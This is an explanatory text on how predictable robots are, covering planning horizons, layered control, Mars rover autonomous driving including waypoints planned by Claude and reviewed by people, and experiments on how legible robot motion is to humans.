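Ignorance of the surroundings limits predictions about real robots far more often. When Brooks simulated the robot Allen, he added a random error of up to 5% to every turn and forward movement. On a right-angle turn, that is up to 4.5 degrees, which puts the robot almost 80 centimetres to one side after ten metres. It may then hit the door frame instead of going through the doorway.

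### The dead end

A robot that reacts without planning is at the greatest disadvantage when it has to move away from its goal to reach it. In the map below, R is the robot, G is its goal, and # marks a U-shaped wall open on the left.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  R  #  G
.  #  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The robot can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It has the map and looks for the sequence of moves that ends nearest to the goal, counting the distance in squares as if the wall weren't there. If no sequence ends nearer than its current square, it stays put. It starts two squares from the goal.

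To get out, the robot has to go three squares left, two up and five right. These ten moves bring it to the top right corner, which is two squares from the goal, the same distance as where it started. The eleventh move, one square down, is the first to bring it closer to the goal than it started, and the twelfth reaches the goal. The robot therefore needs a horizon of at least eleven moves to leave the dead end, and with a horizon of ten it stays there permanently.

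A robot that starts at the closed end of a dead end d squares deep needs a horizon of 2d + 5 moves to get out, which is 25 moves when the dead end is ten squares deep. If the robot instead starts one square to the left of the map, level with the opening, a horizon of nine moves is enough for it to go round the wall without entering. With that horizon, it would never leave if it started at the closed end.

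There are almost 49 million sequences of eleven moves, but many lead to the same square, and at most 265 squares are within eleven moves, so a sensible program doesn't try every sequence. This saves less work when the program also has to track the robot's speed and people walking about.

Instead of planning a route, a robot could keep one side against the wall and follow it round. In this example it would reach the goal in the same twelve moves, and a porter could predict its path by looking at the wall. Such a robot needs a rule for when to leave the wall, or it may circle an obstacle for ever. Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov showed in 1987 that a little memory is enough to prevent this. The robot goes all the way round the obstacle, remembers the point closest to the goal, returns to it and sets off from there. If the goal can be reached, this method will get the robot there. It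 largely removes the conflict between predictability and capability, but the route is often very long and takes more time.

### Planning again after every step

In *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, a robot plans several moves ahead but takes only the first, then senses its surroundings again and makes a new plan. The end of the plan, called the horizon, moves forward with the robot. Winfield's e-puck worked in much this way, choosing again every half second.

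Replanning makes up for some errors in the model. If a porter parks a trolley on the route, the next plan can go round it, and a slipping wheel puts the robot off course only until the next measurement. But the robot may switch between two plans that are almost equally good. Designers can discourage this by adding a penalty for departing from the previous plan, which also makes the robot easier to predict.

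A longer planning horizon isn't always better, even with unlimited computing time. The robot's sensors may not reach that far, and errors in its predictions build up. Mars rovers, for example, judge the ground only a few metres ahead when driving themselves. Software that learns from recorded data has a related problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park and colleagues trained such software on long simulated tasks, with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many methods levelled off well short of the best possible performance, but improved substantially when the researchers shortened the horizon over which the software had to learn the value of its actions.

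How well an onlooker can predict a robot with a longer horizon depends on what they know. Someone standing inside the U-shaped wall who can see the robot and knows where the goal is would expect it to stay against the wall nearest the goal. It does so with any horizon from one to ten moves, but with a horizon of eleven it turns round and drives away. To predict this, the person would need to know the horizon and the length of the walls, and an error of a single move would make the prediction wrong.

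Even then, the person inside couldn't say whether the robot would take the upper or lower route, because the two are equally long. A box halfway along the upper route would determine which one the robot takes, but the person can't see the box. In general, the further ahead a robot looks, the more its next move can depend on things that someone beside it doesn't know.

Someone watching the whole scene from a balcony can predict a robot with a long planning horizon more easily than one with a short horizon. They can see the shortest way to the goal, and a robot that looks far enough ahead will take it. A robot with a short horizon may instead drive into a dead end that the observer can see.

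### Planners above, reflexes below

Many designers put a slow planner above fast reflexes. In a common arrangement, the top layer plans a route, which may take seconds or minutes. A middle layer chooses a behaviour for the current stretch, such as following a corridor or going through a door, and checks whether that behaviour is working. The bottom layer runs many times a second and keeps the robot from hitting obstacles.

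Shakey already had a reactive layer below its planner, and Kuipers and colleagues describe it as the first robot with layered control software. In that layer, a short table of conditions and actions controlled how Shakey went through a door. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it drove through. If it was only near the door, it lined up, and if it had no information about whether the door was open, it took a picture. After each action the program went back to the top of the table, so Shakey kept trying. This layer reacted much as Brooks's robots did later, though it used Shakey's model of the world as well as its sensors.

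Brooks objected to putting planners on top of reflexes because he thought they merely pushed the limits of the reasoning system a little further into the future. In the dead-end example, a planner that looks ten moves ahead gets stuck however good its reflexes are, and one that looks eleven moves ahead gets stuck if the dead end is one square deeper. The objection is weaker in a building whose corridors have a known, finite length, because a planner can search the whole map and leave the reflexes to deal with people and trolleys. The objection still mostly holds in places that nobody has mapped.

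Layers also let people predict the behaviour that affects them without understanding the whole robot. A nurse who steps in front of the medicine robot needs to know only that the halt reflex works, whatever route the planner has chosen. The route does matter to a nurse waiting on a ward upstairs, who has little reason to care how the robot gets round people on the way.

Neither of them can predict the exact path, and neither can the planner. Brooks notes that Allen never quite followed the headings from its top layer because the avoidance layer kept steering it off course, so the top layer had to use wheel measurements to track where the robot had gone. If the hospital's robot showed its planned route on a screen, porters would know which corridor to expect it in, but not which side it would pass them on, because that would depend on where they were standing when it arrived.

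## Mars rovers: scripted drives and self-chosen routes

People who drive rovers on Mars cannot react in time when a rover does something unexpected, because a radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to make the round trip and they usually send commands only once a day. They have to decide beforehand how much of a drive to script and how much to leave to the rover. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how operators made this choice for Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that NASA landed in January 2004. All three researchers worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the centre in California that runs NASA's Mars rovers.

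The operators worked in Martian days, called sols, which are about 40 minutes longer than days on Earth. Each morning they sent the rover a sequence of commands to drive, take pictures and use its robotic arm. At the end of the sol, the rover sent back pictures and measurements, which they used to write the next sequence. If the rover turned the wrong way at a rock, they found out only after the drive.

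In the 1970s, Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers more than 40 kilometres across the Moon by steering from pictures, which is practical because the Moon is so close to Earth. NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, could do some of its own driving in 1997, but its operators made little use of this ability, partly out of caution.

### The drive modes

In a *directed* drive, Spirit or Opportunity followed a route that operators had specified as arcs, straight lines and turns on the spot. In *autonomous navigation*, or AutoNav, the operators gave the rover a goal and it chose its own arcs using pictures of the ground. In *visual odometry*, or VisOdom, the rover compared successive pictures to measure how far it had moved, because wheel rotation doesn't give the true distance when the wheels slip. VisOdom alone did not detect obstacles.

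| Drive mode | Checks the ground ahead? | Measures slip? | Speed (metres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | No | No | up to 124 |
| AutoNav | Yes | No | 10 to 36 |
| VisOdom | No | Yes | up to 10 |
| AutoNav with VisOdom | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The rovers' 20 MHz processor often took two or three minutes to process one pair of pictures. VisOdom needed a new pair about every 60 centimetres, because pictures taken further apart didn't overlap enough. At 10 metres an hour, that is one pair every 3.6 minutes.

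During directed drives, which the operators called "blind", the rover could still compare its tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with preset limits eight times a second, and stop if any of them was too high. On the plains that Opportunity crossed, the main danger was a hole too shallow to show up in pictures from a distance. A software update in April 2004 let the rover stop when its suspension bent unusually far. It could then back up several metres and continue with AutoNav, which could detect holes.

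### How the rover chose a path

AutoNav went through these steps:

1. Take a pair of pictures with two cameras mounted side by side, and use the differences between them to work out the distance to points on the ground.
2. Divide the surroundings into squares of 20 centimetres.
3. For each square, consider a disc of ground 2.6 metres across, slightly more than the rover needs to turn on the spot. Measure how steep the disc is, how rough it is, and the largest difference in height within it.
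4. Convert each measurement to a score from 0 to 255, and give the square the lowest of the three. The engineers called this number its "goodness".
5. For each of about 96 possible paths, compute a weighted sum of the goodness of the squares it touches.
6. Favour paths that lead towards the goal, and paths close to the direction in which the rover is already steering.
7. Take the best path if its score is above a threshold. If not, photograph the ground on the side away from the goal and look for a path there. If there is still no good path, end the drive.

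Typical limits were a slope of 20 degrees, a roughness of 7 centimetres and a step of 20 centimetres. If perfectly flat ground scored 255 and ground at the limit scored 0, a disc with a slope of 10 degrees, a roughness of 1.4 centimetres and a 15-centimetre rock would score about 128, 204 and 64. Its goodness would be 64, the lowest of the three.

The rover used receding-horizon control and drove at most two metres between choices. It favoured its current direction, which made it less likely to dither as Winfield's e-puck did. But its map reached only five or six metres, so it could get stuck in a dead end, like the robot behind the U-shaped wall. In mid-2006 JPL sent both rovers a program that planned over a wider area and could make them backtrack.

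The operators had the whole program but couldn't predict the rover's path over ground they hadn't seen, because the rover's choice depended on pictures it hadn't taken yet.

### Fifty metres by script, twenty by AutoNav

Spirit and Opportunity ran on solar power, and limits on energy and temperature usually left only one and a half to two hours a sol for driving. On level ground, the operators therefore scripted the drive as far as they could see clearly and used AutoNav for the rest. Biesiadecki and colleagues give the example of a rover that covers 50 metres in 25 minutes by script and then another 20 metres in an hour with AutoNav.

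Using AutoNav for the whole 70-metre drive would have taken between about 2 hours (at 36 metres per hour) and 7 hours (at 10 metres per hour). With VisOdom also on, it would have taken up to 12 hours. In two hours, AutoNav alone would have covered 20 to 72 metres, so it could have matched the mixed drive only on the easiest ground.

Operators could script a drive only as far as their knowledge of the terrain and the rover's position allowed. In Gusev Crater, where Spirit landed, the firm plains often allowed blind drives of up to 70 metres. Beyond that, the pictures no longer showed rocks reliably, and the operators couldn't predict the rover's position accurately enough to steer it between the rocks. A slight rise 50 metres away could hide several metres of ground behind it. On sol 109, the operators wanted Spirit to continue over a rise and down a slope that no camera had photographed,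 so AutoNav was the only option. Pictures taken afterwards showed that it had steered correctly round large rocks.

A scripted drive took more human work than one using AutoNav. In the first few months, writing a sequence for a drive of 20 to 40 metres often took up to ten hours. Once practised, the operators needed two to four hours for a drive of over 100 metres. With AutoNav, the rover found the smaller obstacles itself, though the operators usually still chose *waypoints*, intermediate goals that kept it away from the worst areas. The operators accepted the extra work of scripting because driving time on Mars was usually scarcer than planning time on Earth.

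The operators could also adapt to new ground faster than the rover's software could. On sol 339, a potato-sized rock jammed in one of Spirit's wheels and took a week to remove. After that, the operators knew to be careful with that mixture of sand and small rocks. More than 100 sols later, on similar ground, they had the rover check for slip. It stopped when slip exceeded 90%, with two more rocks close to falling into the wheels. Changing the rover's software to deal with new ground took months or even a year, because JPL had to write, test and transmit the new code.

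### Making the end of a drive predictable

The operators often needed the rover to end its drive where it could use its arm the next sol. No camera could see the ground beneath the front of the rover, where the arm would reach, so the rover had to photograph that ground from half a metre to three metres away before driving forward. But after a stretch of AutoNav, nobody could predict where the rover would be, and a scripted move forward might drive it into a rock.

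JPL's solution was the *guarded arc*. The operators fixed the direction and length of the last move, and the rover made it only after checking that the ground along it was safe. The operators still didn't know where the move would begin, but they knew that the rover would either make it as written or stay where it was. On sol 147, the ground check kept Spirit from driving into a rock.

On slopes, the rover slipped, so it needed VisOdom to track its position. Running AutoNav as well was usually too slow, and without it the rover couldn't detect new obstacles. Operators therefore marked dangerous areas on a map as *keep-out zones*, and the rover stopped before entering one. Outside these zones, it could choose its own arcs to correct for slipping.

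The operators also wrote conditional commands for approaching a rock. In one such sequence, the rover takes a 30-centimetre step if it is more than 1.3 metres from the target, and repeats this several times. It then does the same with 10-centimetre steps and a limit of 1.1 metres. A rover that starts 2.5 metres away and doesn't slip takes four long steps and two short ones, and stops at 1.1 metres. If it slips by half at every step, it needs eight long steps and four short ones but stops at the same place, provided the sequence contains enough steps. The operators can therefore predict where the rover will stop, but not how many steps it will take.

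### Slopes that nobody could predict

Directed drives were very accurate on firm, level ground. Spirit's position error was 3% over two kilometres. On slopes of loose material, neither the operators nor the software could predict how the wheels would behave.

On sol 399, Spirit was climbing towards a high point called Larry's Lookout when it reached 100% slip on a 16-degree slope, meaning its wheels turned without moving it forward. A few metres further on, it climbed a 19-degree slope with only 20% slip. The operators could see no difference between the two surfaces. The rover's software could not have helped because it measured only the shape of the ground. If the two slopes were equally smooth, it would have rated the 16-degree one as safer.

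Opportunity had crossed many sand ripples without trouble before sol 446, when its wheels sank more than halfway into one. Planners spent weeks freeing it. In the hills Spirit climbed, slip of up to 50% and closely spaced rocks often limited blind drives to 3 to 10 metres. Because VisOdom measured slip during the drive, operators could send the rover further, even though it drove at a twelfth of the speed. They first set it to stop at 40% slip, but it stopped too often, so they raised the limit to nearly 100%.

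Later rovers have not solved this problem. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes slip as fairly easy to measure as it happens but very hard to predict from pictures. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) still lists slip and soft soil among the things that can't be detected from the shape of the ground, and proposes adding a learned estimate of them to the existing geometric checks.

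In September and October 2024, the rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, began climbing out of Jezero Crater by a hill called Summerland Trail. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the route planners expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and the surface resembled ground that Perseverance and its predecessor Curiosity had crossed before. The soil was much looser than expected, and drive after drive stopped early. The operators tried driving across the slope, driving backwards, and combining the two, until the rover reached a rockier side of the hill where its wheels could grip. At a nearby site, it slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to study.

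### From 6% to 90%

Spirit and Opportunity used AutoNav for about 5% of the distance they drove, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. That is roughly 2.7 of their combined 53 kilometres. Biesiadecki and colleagues had already counted more than 2.7 kilometres of self-navigated driving by May 2005. If the two figures measure the same thing, the rovers did almost all of it in their first year and a half, and their operators then went back to writing routes.

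Curiosity drove itself for about 6.2% of its distance, while Perseverance did so for about 90% of its distance up to October 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), an article about a journal paper by JPL's Olivier Toupet, Hiro Ono and colleagues.

The 90% needs some care. Maimone and colleagues also write that Perseverance did "over 90%" of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown of its drives up to December 2025 gives a lower figure:

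| Perseverance's drive mode | Share of distance | Average speed (metres per hour) | Longest distance in one sol (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own way round obstacles | 75% | 93 | 403 |
| Follows a set path, stops for obstacles | 0.6% | 91 | 39 |
| Follows a set path regardless | 23% | 82 | 93 |

The higher figure probably includes drives in which the rover mapped the hazards ahead but still followed the path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is the better measure of how often the rover chose its own path, and it is still about twelve times Curiosity's share.

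Perseverance's software, Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav), ranks about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, by criteria such as travel time and roughness. It then runs a slow collision check on only a few of the best. The check conservatively estimates the rover's clearance and takes into account which way the rover is facing. The older software treated the rover as a disc, so it rejected gaps that a long, narrow vehicle could fit through. According to JPL, Perseverance can pass through much denser fields of rocks than Curiosity, and can sometimes drive with a rock between its wheels.

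*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) reports tests of an extra program that learned to put better paths nearer the top of ENav's list. With it, the rover needed far fewer collision checks and succeeded at least as often. An engineer would have trouble explaining why the program ranked one path above another, but a path still had to pass the same collision check before the rover could take it.

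The largest change was in timing. Curiosity had to stop while it worked out each move. According to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026), ENav goes through much the same steps but in parallel, so the rover can usually work out its next move while driving. Perseverance has a second computer for this, with special hardware for processing images. On 19 June 2025, it drove 411.7 metres in one sol, choosing its own route for 403 of them. In October 2026, after five and a half years on Mars, it passed the record of 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity had set over nearly fifteen years. Mark Maimone, a co-author of both the 2007 and the 2026 papers, told Universe Today that Perseverance "did so by making its own decisions about the path".

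### Why operators accepted less predictable paths

In the summer of 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives the straight route as 520 metres, including two stops to inspect boulders. The rover drove 759 metres, 46% more, largely because it went around rocks that were not visible in orbital images. Nobody could have planned that path in advance. But the crossing took six sols of driving, and a team member estimated that Curiosity would have needed about twelve more sols.

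Earlier operators trusted AutoNav but used it little, and their main complaint was that it was slow. It had kept Spirit and Opportunity safe, and operators relied on it completely when they sent a rover over the horizon. Ono likewise calls stopping to work out each move the "main speed bump" for Curiosity. Spirit lost at least 70% of its speed when it chose its own path. That penalty has clearly gone with Perseverance, which averages 93 metres an hour when it chooses its path and 82 when it follows its operators' route. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because operators tend to write the route themselves on difficult ground.

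Operators can still script a drive only across terrain visible in the rover's images. Perseverance's longest scripted distance in a sol was 93 metres, less than a quarter of the longest distance it covered in a sol when choosing its own route. An operator who insisted on knowing the path in advance would have had to accept much shorter drives.

The operators kept the kinds of predictability they needed most. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains that they can still mark keep-out zones, as well as "keep-in" zones that the rover may not leave. They can therefore rule out areas even if they can't predict the rover's route. If it finds no safe path, it stops, which is rarely dangerous because almost nothing moves on Mars. The worst result is usually a lost sol, though sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit when it drove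 into a soft patch in 2009.

These zones work only if the rover knows where it is. If its position estimate is five metres off, the ground it avoids will be five metres off too. In February 2026 Perseverance began to correct its position estimate by matching its own pictures to a map made from orbit. It did this on a faster processor with faulty memory, so it repeated the calculation and accepted an answer only when two runs agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. JPL hopes this will allow drives of a kilometre or more from a single plan.

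Operators also let the rover drive itself more in stages. They supervised its navigation closely for the first 64 sols, and at first they didn't allow it to drive itself on slopes of more than 16 degrees. They based this limit on a test rover's worst results on sand dunes. For two months in spring 2024, steep slopes and dense rocks ruled out self-navigation, and the operators had to script every drive. They raised the limit after thousands of metres of experience and many simulated drives. Much of the new software for difficult ground didn't reach the rover until August 2025, and some of its features stayed switched off longer because JPL had taken motors from its test rover and couldn't finish the driving tests.

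Saving labour may be a growing reason to let the rover choose its own route. Maimone and colleagues report that the team operating Perseverance lost 25 people, or 53% of its members, during the period they cover, and that JPL could replace only 40% of those who left because of budget cuts. But these losses can't have caused the original change to self-chosen routes, because Perseverance was already driving itself for 95% of the distance on its early dash to the river delta, when the team was at full strength.

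Sometimes the operators overrode the rover's safety rules. In late 2024, it crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that VisOdom had nothing to track, and two drives ended early. VisOdom had worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but 42% of its failures occurred on this stretch. For the next drive, the operators turned off the rule that stopped the rover after repeated failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving, and the ground there had proved firm. The rule was a good general precaution, but people who knew the soil and the wheels had to judge that it was unnecessary there.

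### A rover that rearranges its day

Operators also have to schedule a rover's other activities. If they allow 90 minutes for a drive and the rover finishes in 60, a fixed timetable leaves it idle for half an hour. JPL therefore designed a scheduler for Perseverance that can rearrange activities on Mars during the sol. It places activities in order of priority, subject to limits on time and energy, and doesn't go back to move one it has already placed.

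Even such a simple method can surprise people. Suppose the rover has 100 units of energy for four activities, in order of priority: a drive that needs 50, photographs that need 40, drilling that needs 30 and a weather measurement that needs 10. The drive and the photographs leave 10 units, so the scheduler skips the drilling and includes the weather measurement. If the drive uses only 30 units, the scheduler can include the drilling, but this takes all the remaining energy and leaves none for the weather measurement.

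A scientist waiting for the weather data would want to know why the scheduler left the observation out. In 2020 Jagriti Agrawal, Amruta Yelamanchili and Steve Chien of JPL described a tool called Crosscheck, which displays the schedule, identifies the constraints that kept an activity out, and suggests which ones to relax. Operators can use it before they send the plan. In the example, it could show that there wasn't enough energy, and the scientist could ask for a higher priority or a shorter drilling session. Crosscheck makes the scheduler easier for operators to predict without making it less flexible, but they still can't know how much energy the drive will take.

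### Waypoints from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human planners normally set the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and advice from years of driving the Perseverance rover. Claude then examined pictures and slope measurements from orbit, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. After reviewing and revising the route, it wrote the commands in the rover's language. The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for every drive, which checked more than 500,000 variables, and then sent them to Mars. Perseverance still used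 its own navigation to avoid obstacles between the waypoints.

JPL says that Claude planned the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the rover's drivers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers adjusted it because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model well, so its admission that people corrected the plan is more convincing than the prediction it attributes to the engineers, that the method will halve planning time. Two drives are too few to establish how often such a plan would need correcting.

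Using Claude did little to make the rover itself less predictable. A language model's choice of waypoints may be hard to predict, but the operators didn't have to predict it, because people had read, changed and tested a fixed list of waypoints before the rover moved, much like the printout of Shakey's plan. The path between waypoints was as hard to predict as on any other self-navigated drive.

To halve their planning time, however, the operators will have to spend less time looking for mistakes. The simulation can show that a route is safe on the map it uses, but it won't include a ripple that the map lacks. On the December drives, the drivers themselves compared the route with the pictures from the ground.

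## Experiments on whether people can foresee a robot's next move

Perseverance's operators could accept a path they hadn't foreseen because nothing else was moving near the rover. But someone who shares a table with a robot arm has a few seconds to work out what it is about to do, and may have to act before it finishes. Since 2013, several research groups have measured how well people do this by showing them part of a robot's movement, asking them what comes next, and counting how often they are right.

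### Guessing the path and guessing the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictable motion does not automatically make a robot's intentions clear, contrary to a common view. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can guess the path, and legible if an observer who sees the start of the path can guess the goal. The best path for one may therefore be poor for the other.

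Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. The first is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the robot's whole path from start to goal, and C[ξ] is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The function exp(−C) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C. A path that cost nothing would score 1, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by 2.718.

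The second formula is

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

where G\* is the robot's actual goal, ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path that the observer has seen by time t, and P is the probability that the observer then gives to G\*. The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. It could be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The integral signs add everything up from start to finish, so legibility is a weighted average of the observer's confidence in the right answer.

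To estimate that confidence, the model calculates the robot's detour for each possible goal. The detour is the cost of the robot's path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from its current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start. If the observer initially considers every goal equally likely, the probability of each goal is proportional to exp(−detour).

Suppose that two cups stand 10 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, and that paths are compared only by length. The hand is reaching for the right-hand cup. If it moves 10 centimetres straight towards that cup, the detour is 0 for the right-hand cup and only 0.4 centimetres for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the correct cup a probability of 60%. If the hand instead moves its first 10 centimetres at 45 degrees to the right, the detours are 2.7 and 4.8 centimetres,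 and the probability rises to 89%. But the whole path to the cup is then 2.7 centimetres longer, so its predictability score is about a fifteenth of the straight path's.

In an example from Dragan and Srinivasa, HERB, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while a reach that swung out to the right scored 0.42 and 0.67.

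### Five people, five expectations

The researchers recruited 432 people online to find out whether these scores matched what people expected. Some participants saw the robot before it moved, learned its goal, and drew the path they expected. They then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched their expectations. Others watched without knowing the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. The videos showed HERB, a person, or a simulated robot that was a moving dot.

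On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected, but they guessed the goal sooner and more accurately from the exaggerated path. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated path scored 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct path and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences between the paths were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

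People found HERB's direct path no more predictable than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle. One expected the hand to come round from the side because it was big enough to knock over the other object, and another expected the same because the robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and a fifth expected it to push against the neighbouring object for support. No single cost function C could have matched all five answers, so the robot would have needed five different ways of reaching to be predictable to each person.

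Exaggerating a motion also helps people guess the goal only up to a point, although under the formula legibility can keep rising as the hand swings out further. In another experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers capped the cost of the path at different levels. People guessed better as the cap rose from its minimum to 40 units, but no better after that. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw half of a path capped at 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw half of one capped at 40, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

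### Making tea with a robot

Working beside a robot is harder than watching a video of one. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered the matching ingredients from coloured bins. Participants could start gathering sooner if they recognised early which cup the robot was fetching.

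Each participant worked with the robot three times, once with each kind of motion:

- *Functional* motion reached the cup without hitting anything. The planner tried random arm positions until it had connected a path, so the arm often twisted about on the way.
- *Predictable* motion went to the cup efficiently.
- *Legible* motion swung away from the other cup to make the choice clear.

All the movements took the same time. The main test was the third of four orders, in which two cups stood close together. The researchers measured how long each participant took to name the right colour or reach for the right ingredients. Participants took a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were by far the slowest with functional motion, though the comparison was somewhat harsh because the researchers had generated several functional paths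 and chosen the least legible. When the cups stood far apart, predictable and legible motion worked equally well.

The early start didn't clearly save time overall. Fifteen people finished the order sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was too small to be statistically significant. Some of them guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to check.

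Participants rated functional motion lowest on every scale, including trust, safety and fluency. Their ratings of the other two kinds of motion didn't differ significantly, although 12 of the 18 preferred the legible robot when they had to choose. They complained mostly that functional motion was hard to coordinate with, and seldom that it felt unsafe. Several thought the robot was searching for something or trying to trick them. One participant responded almost at once even to functional motion, because he had noticed that the robot always fetched the cups in the same order and could predict its next move without relying on how it moved.

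The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct motion, contrary to the definitions. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had persuaded themselves that they had expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. In a follow-up, 16 people watched the two motions online without having to respond to them, and they chose the direct one as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. A questionnaire completed after a successful shift with a robot may therefore measure how smoothly the work went rather than how well people could foresee the robot's movements.

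### Starting in a way that lets people guess the rest

Knowing a robot's goal still leaves open the order in which it will do things. A nurse may know that the medicine robot has five wards to visit and want to know when it will reach hers. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t-predictable* if someone who knows the overall task and has seen the first t actions can guess all the others. The measure is

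Pₜ = exp(−βc(r)) ÷ Σ exp(−βc(r′))

where r is the rest of the robot's plan, c is its cost, and the sum runs over every possible way r′ of finishing the task from that point. The number β represents how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If β is 0, the observer considers all endings equally likely, and if it is very large, the observer expects only the cheapest.

In the paper's example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 is unclear. If the robot begins at target 1, an observer can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

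Some made-up distances show how the formula works. The robot can visit four remaining targets in 24 orders. Suppose that after target 5, the three shortest orders are 10, 10.2 and 10.5 metres long, and the others are too long to matter. With β = 1, an observer's chance of guessing the shortest is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82 + 0.61), or 41%. If the shortest order after target 1 is also 10 metres, but the next two are 13 metres each, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 91%. The robot must work out both endings before it moves, so here extra planning makes it easier to predict.

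In an online experiment, 200 people watched a simulated robot visit none, one or two of its five or six targets and then guessed the order of the rest. The model's predicted success rates for the different layouts and conditions had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual success rates. People who had seen one move guessed best when the robot's route was planned to be predictable after one move ("1-predictable"), while people who had seen none guessed best when the robot took the shortest route. The 1-predictable robot made its later moves clearer by making its first move more surprising, which is a disadvantage for anyone standing where that first move leads.

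Fisac and colleagues narrowed 270 random layouts to 15. They discarded those in which the three planners didn't all choose different routes, then favoured those with the largest theoretical gains. The average benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of errands.

The robot that optimised for two moves annoyed some people. Those who had seen both moves guessed at least as well with it as with the 1-predictable robot, but they didn't prefer it, and some called its start misleading or odd. Among those who had seen fewer than two moves, one wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." This is probably partly because the formula scores only the actions after the first t, so a planner that follows it strictly can make the first t actions as inefficient as it likes. Fisac and colleagues suggest combining the scores for several values of t.

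The researchers also ran a test with physical robots. Fourteen people used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before a larger, autonomous robot did. They succeeded more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable version.

A robot that applied the same principle to movement would choose the narrower of two passages, because it offers fewer ways to continue. The nurse could then predict its path more accurately, but she would have less room to get past the robot.

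### Mistakes that people can learn

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, varied whether a robot was predictable separately from whether it worked. Their participants steered a Lego robot with spoken commands to a series of coloured rectangles, each of which unlocked a shot at a target. A hidden operator pressed the buttons that made the robot respond. Each participant got one of four versions:

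| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Obeyed every command | Got 30% of commands wrong at first, then apologised and corrected itself |
| Not functional | Always got the same turn wrong, going the opposite way | Got 30% of commands wrong and did not correct itself |

The researchers analysed data from 23 people, who finished sooner, gave fewer commands and paused longer between commands with the predictable versions of the robot. After each game, the robot played pairs of tones and asked whether they were the same. The tones always differed, so the task ended only when the participant gave up or misheard them as the same. People continued longer for a predictable robot, although this result was only borderline significant. Mubin and Bartneck interpret these results as greater patience.

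Some people whose robot always got one turn wrong stopped using that command. Because they could predict the fault, they worked around it and recovered some of the capability the robot had lost. An owner could do the same with Salge and Polani's robot that always rolls in the opposite direction to a wave.

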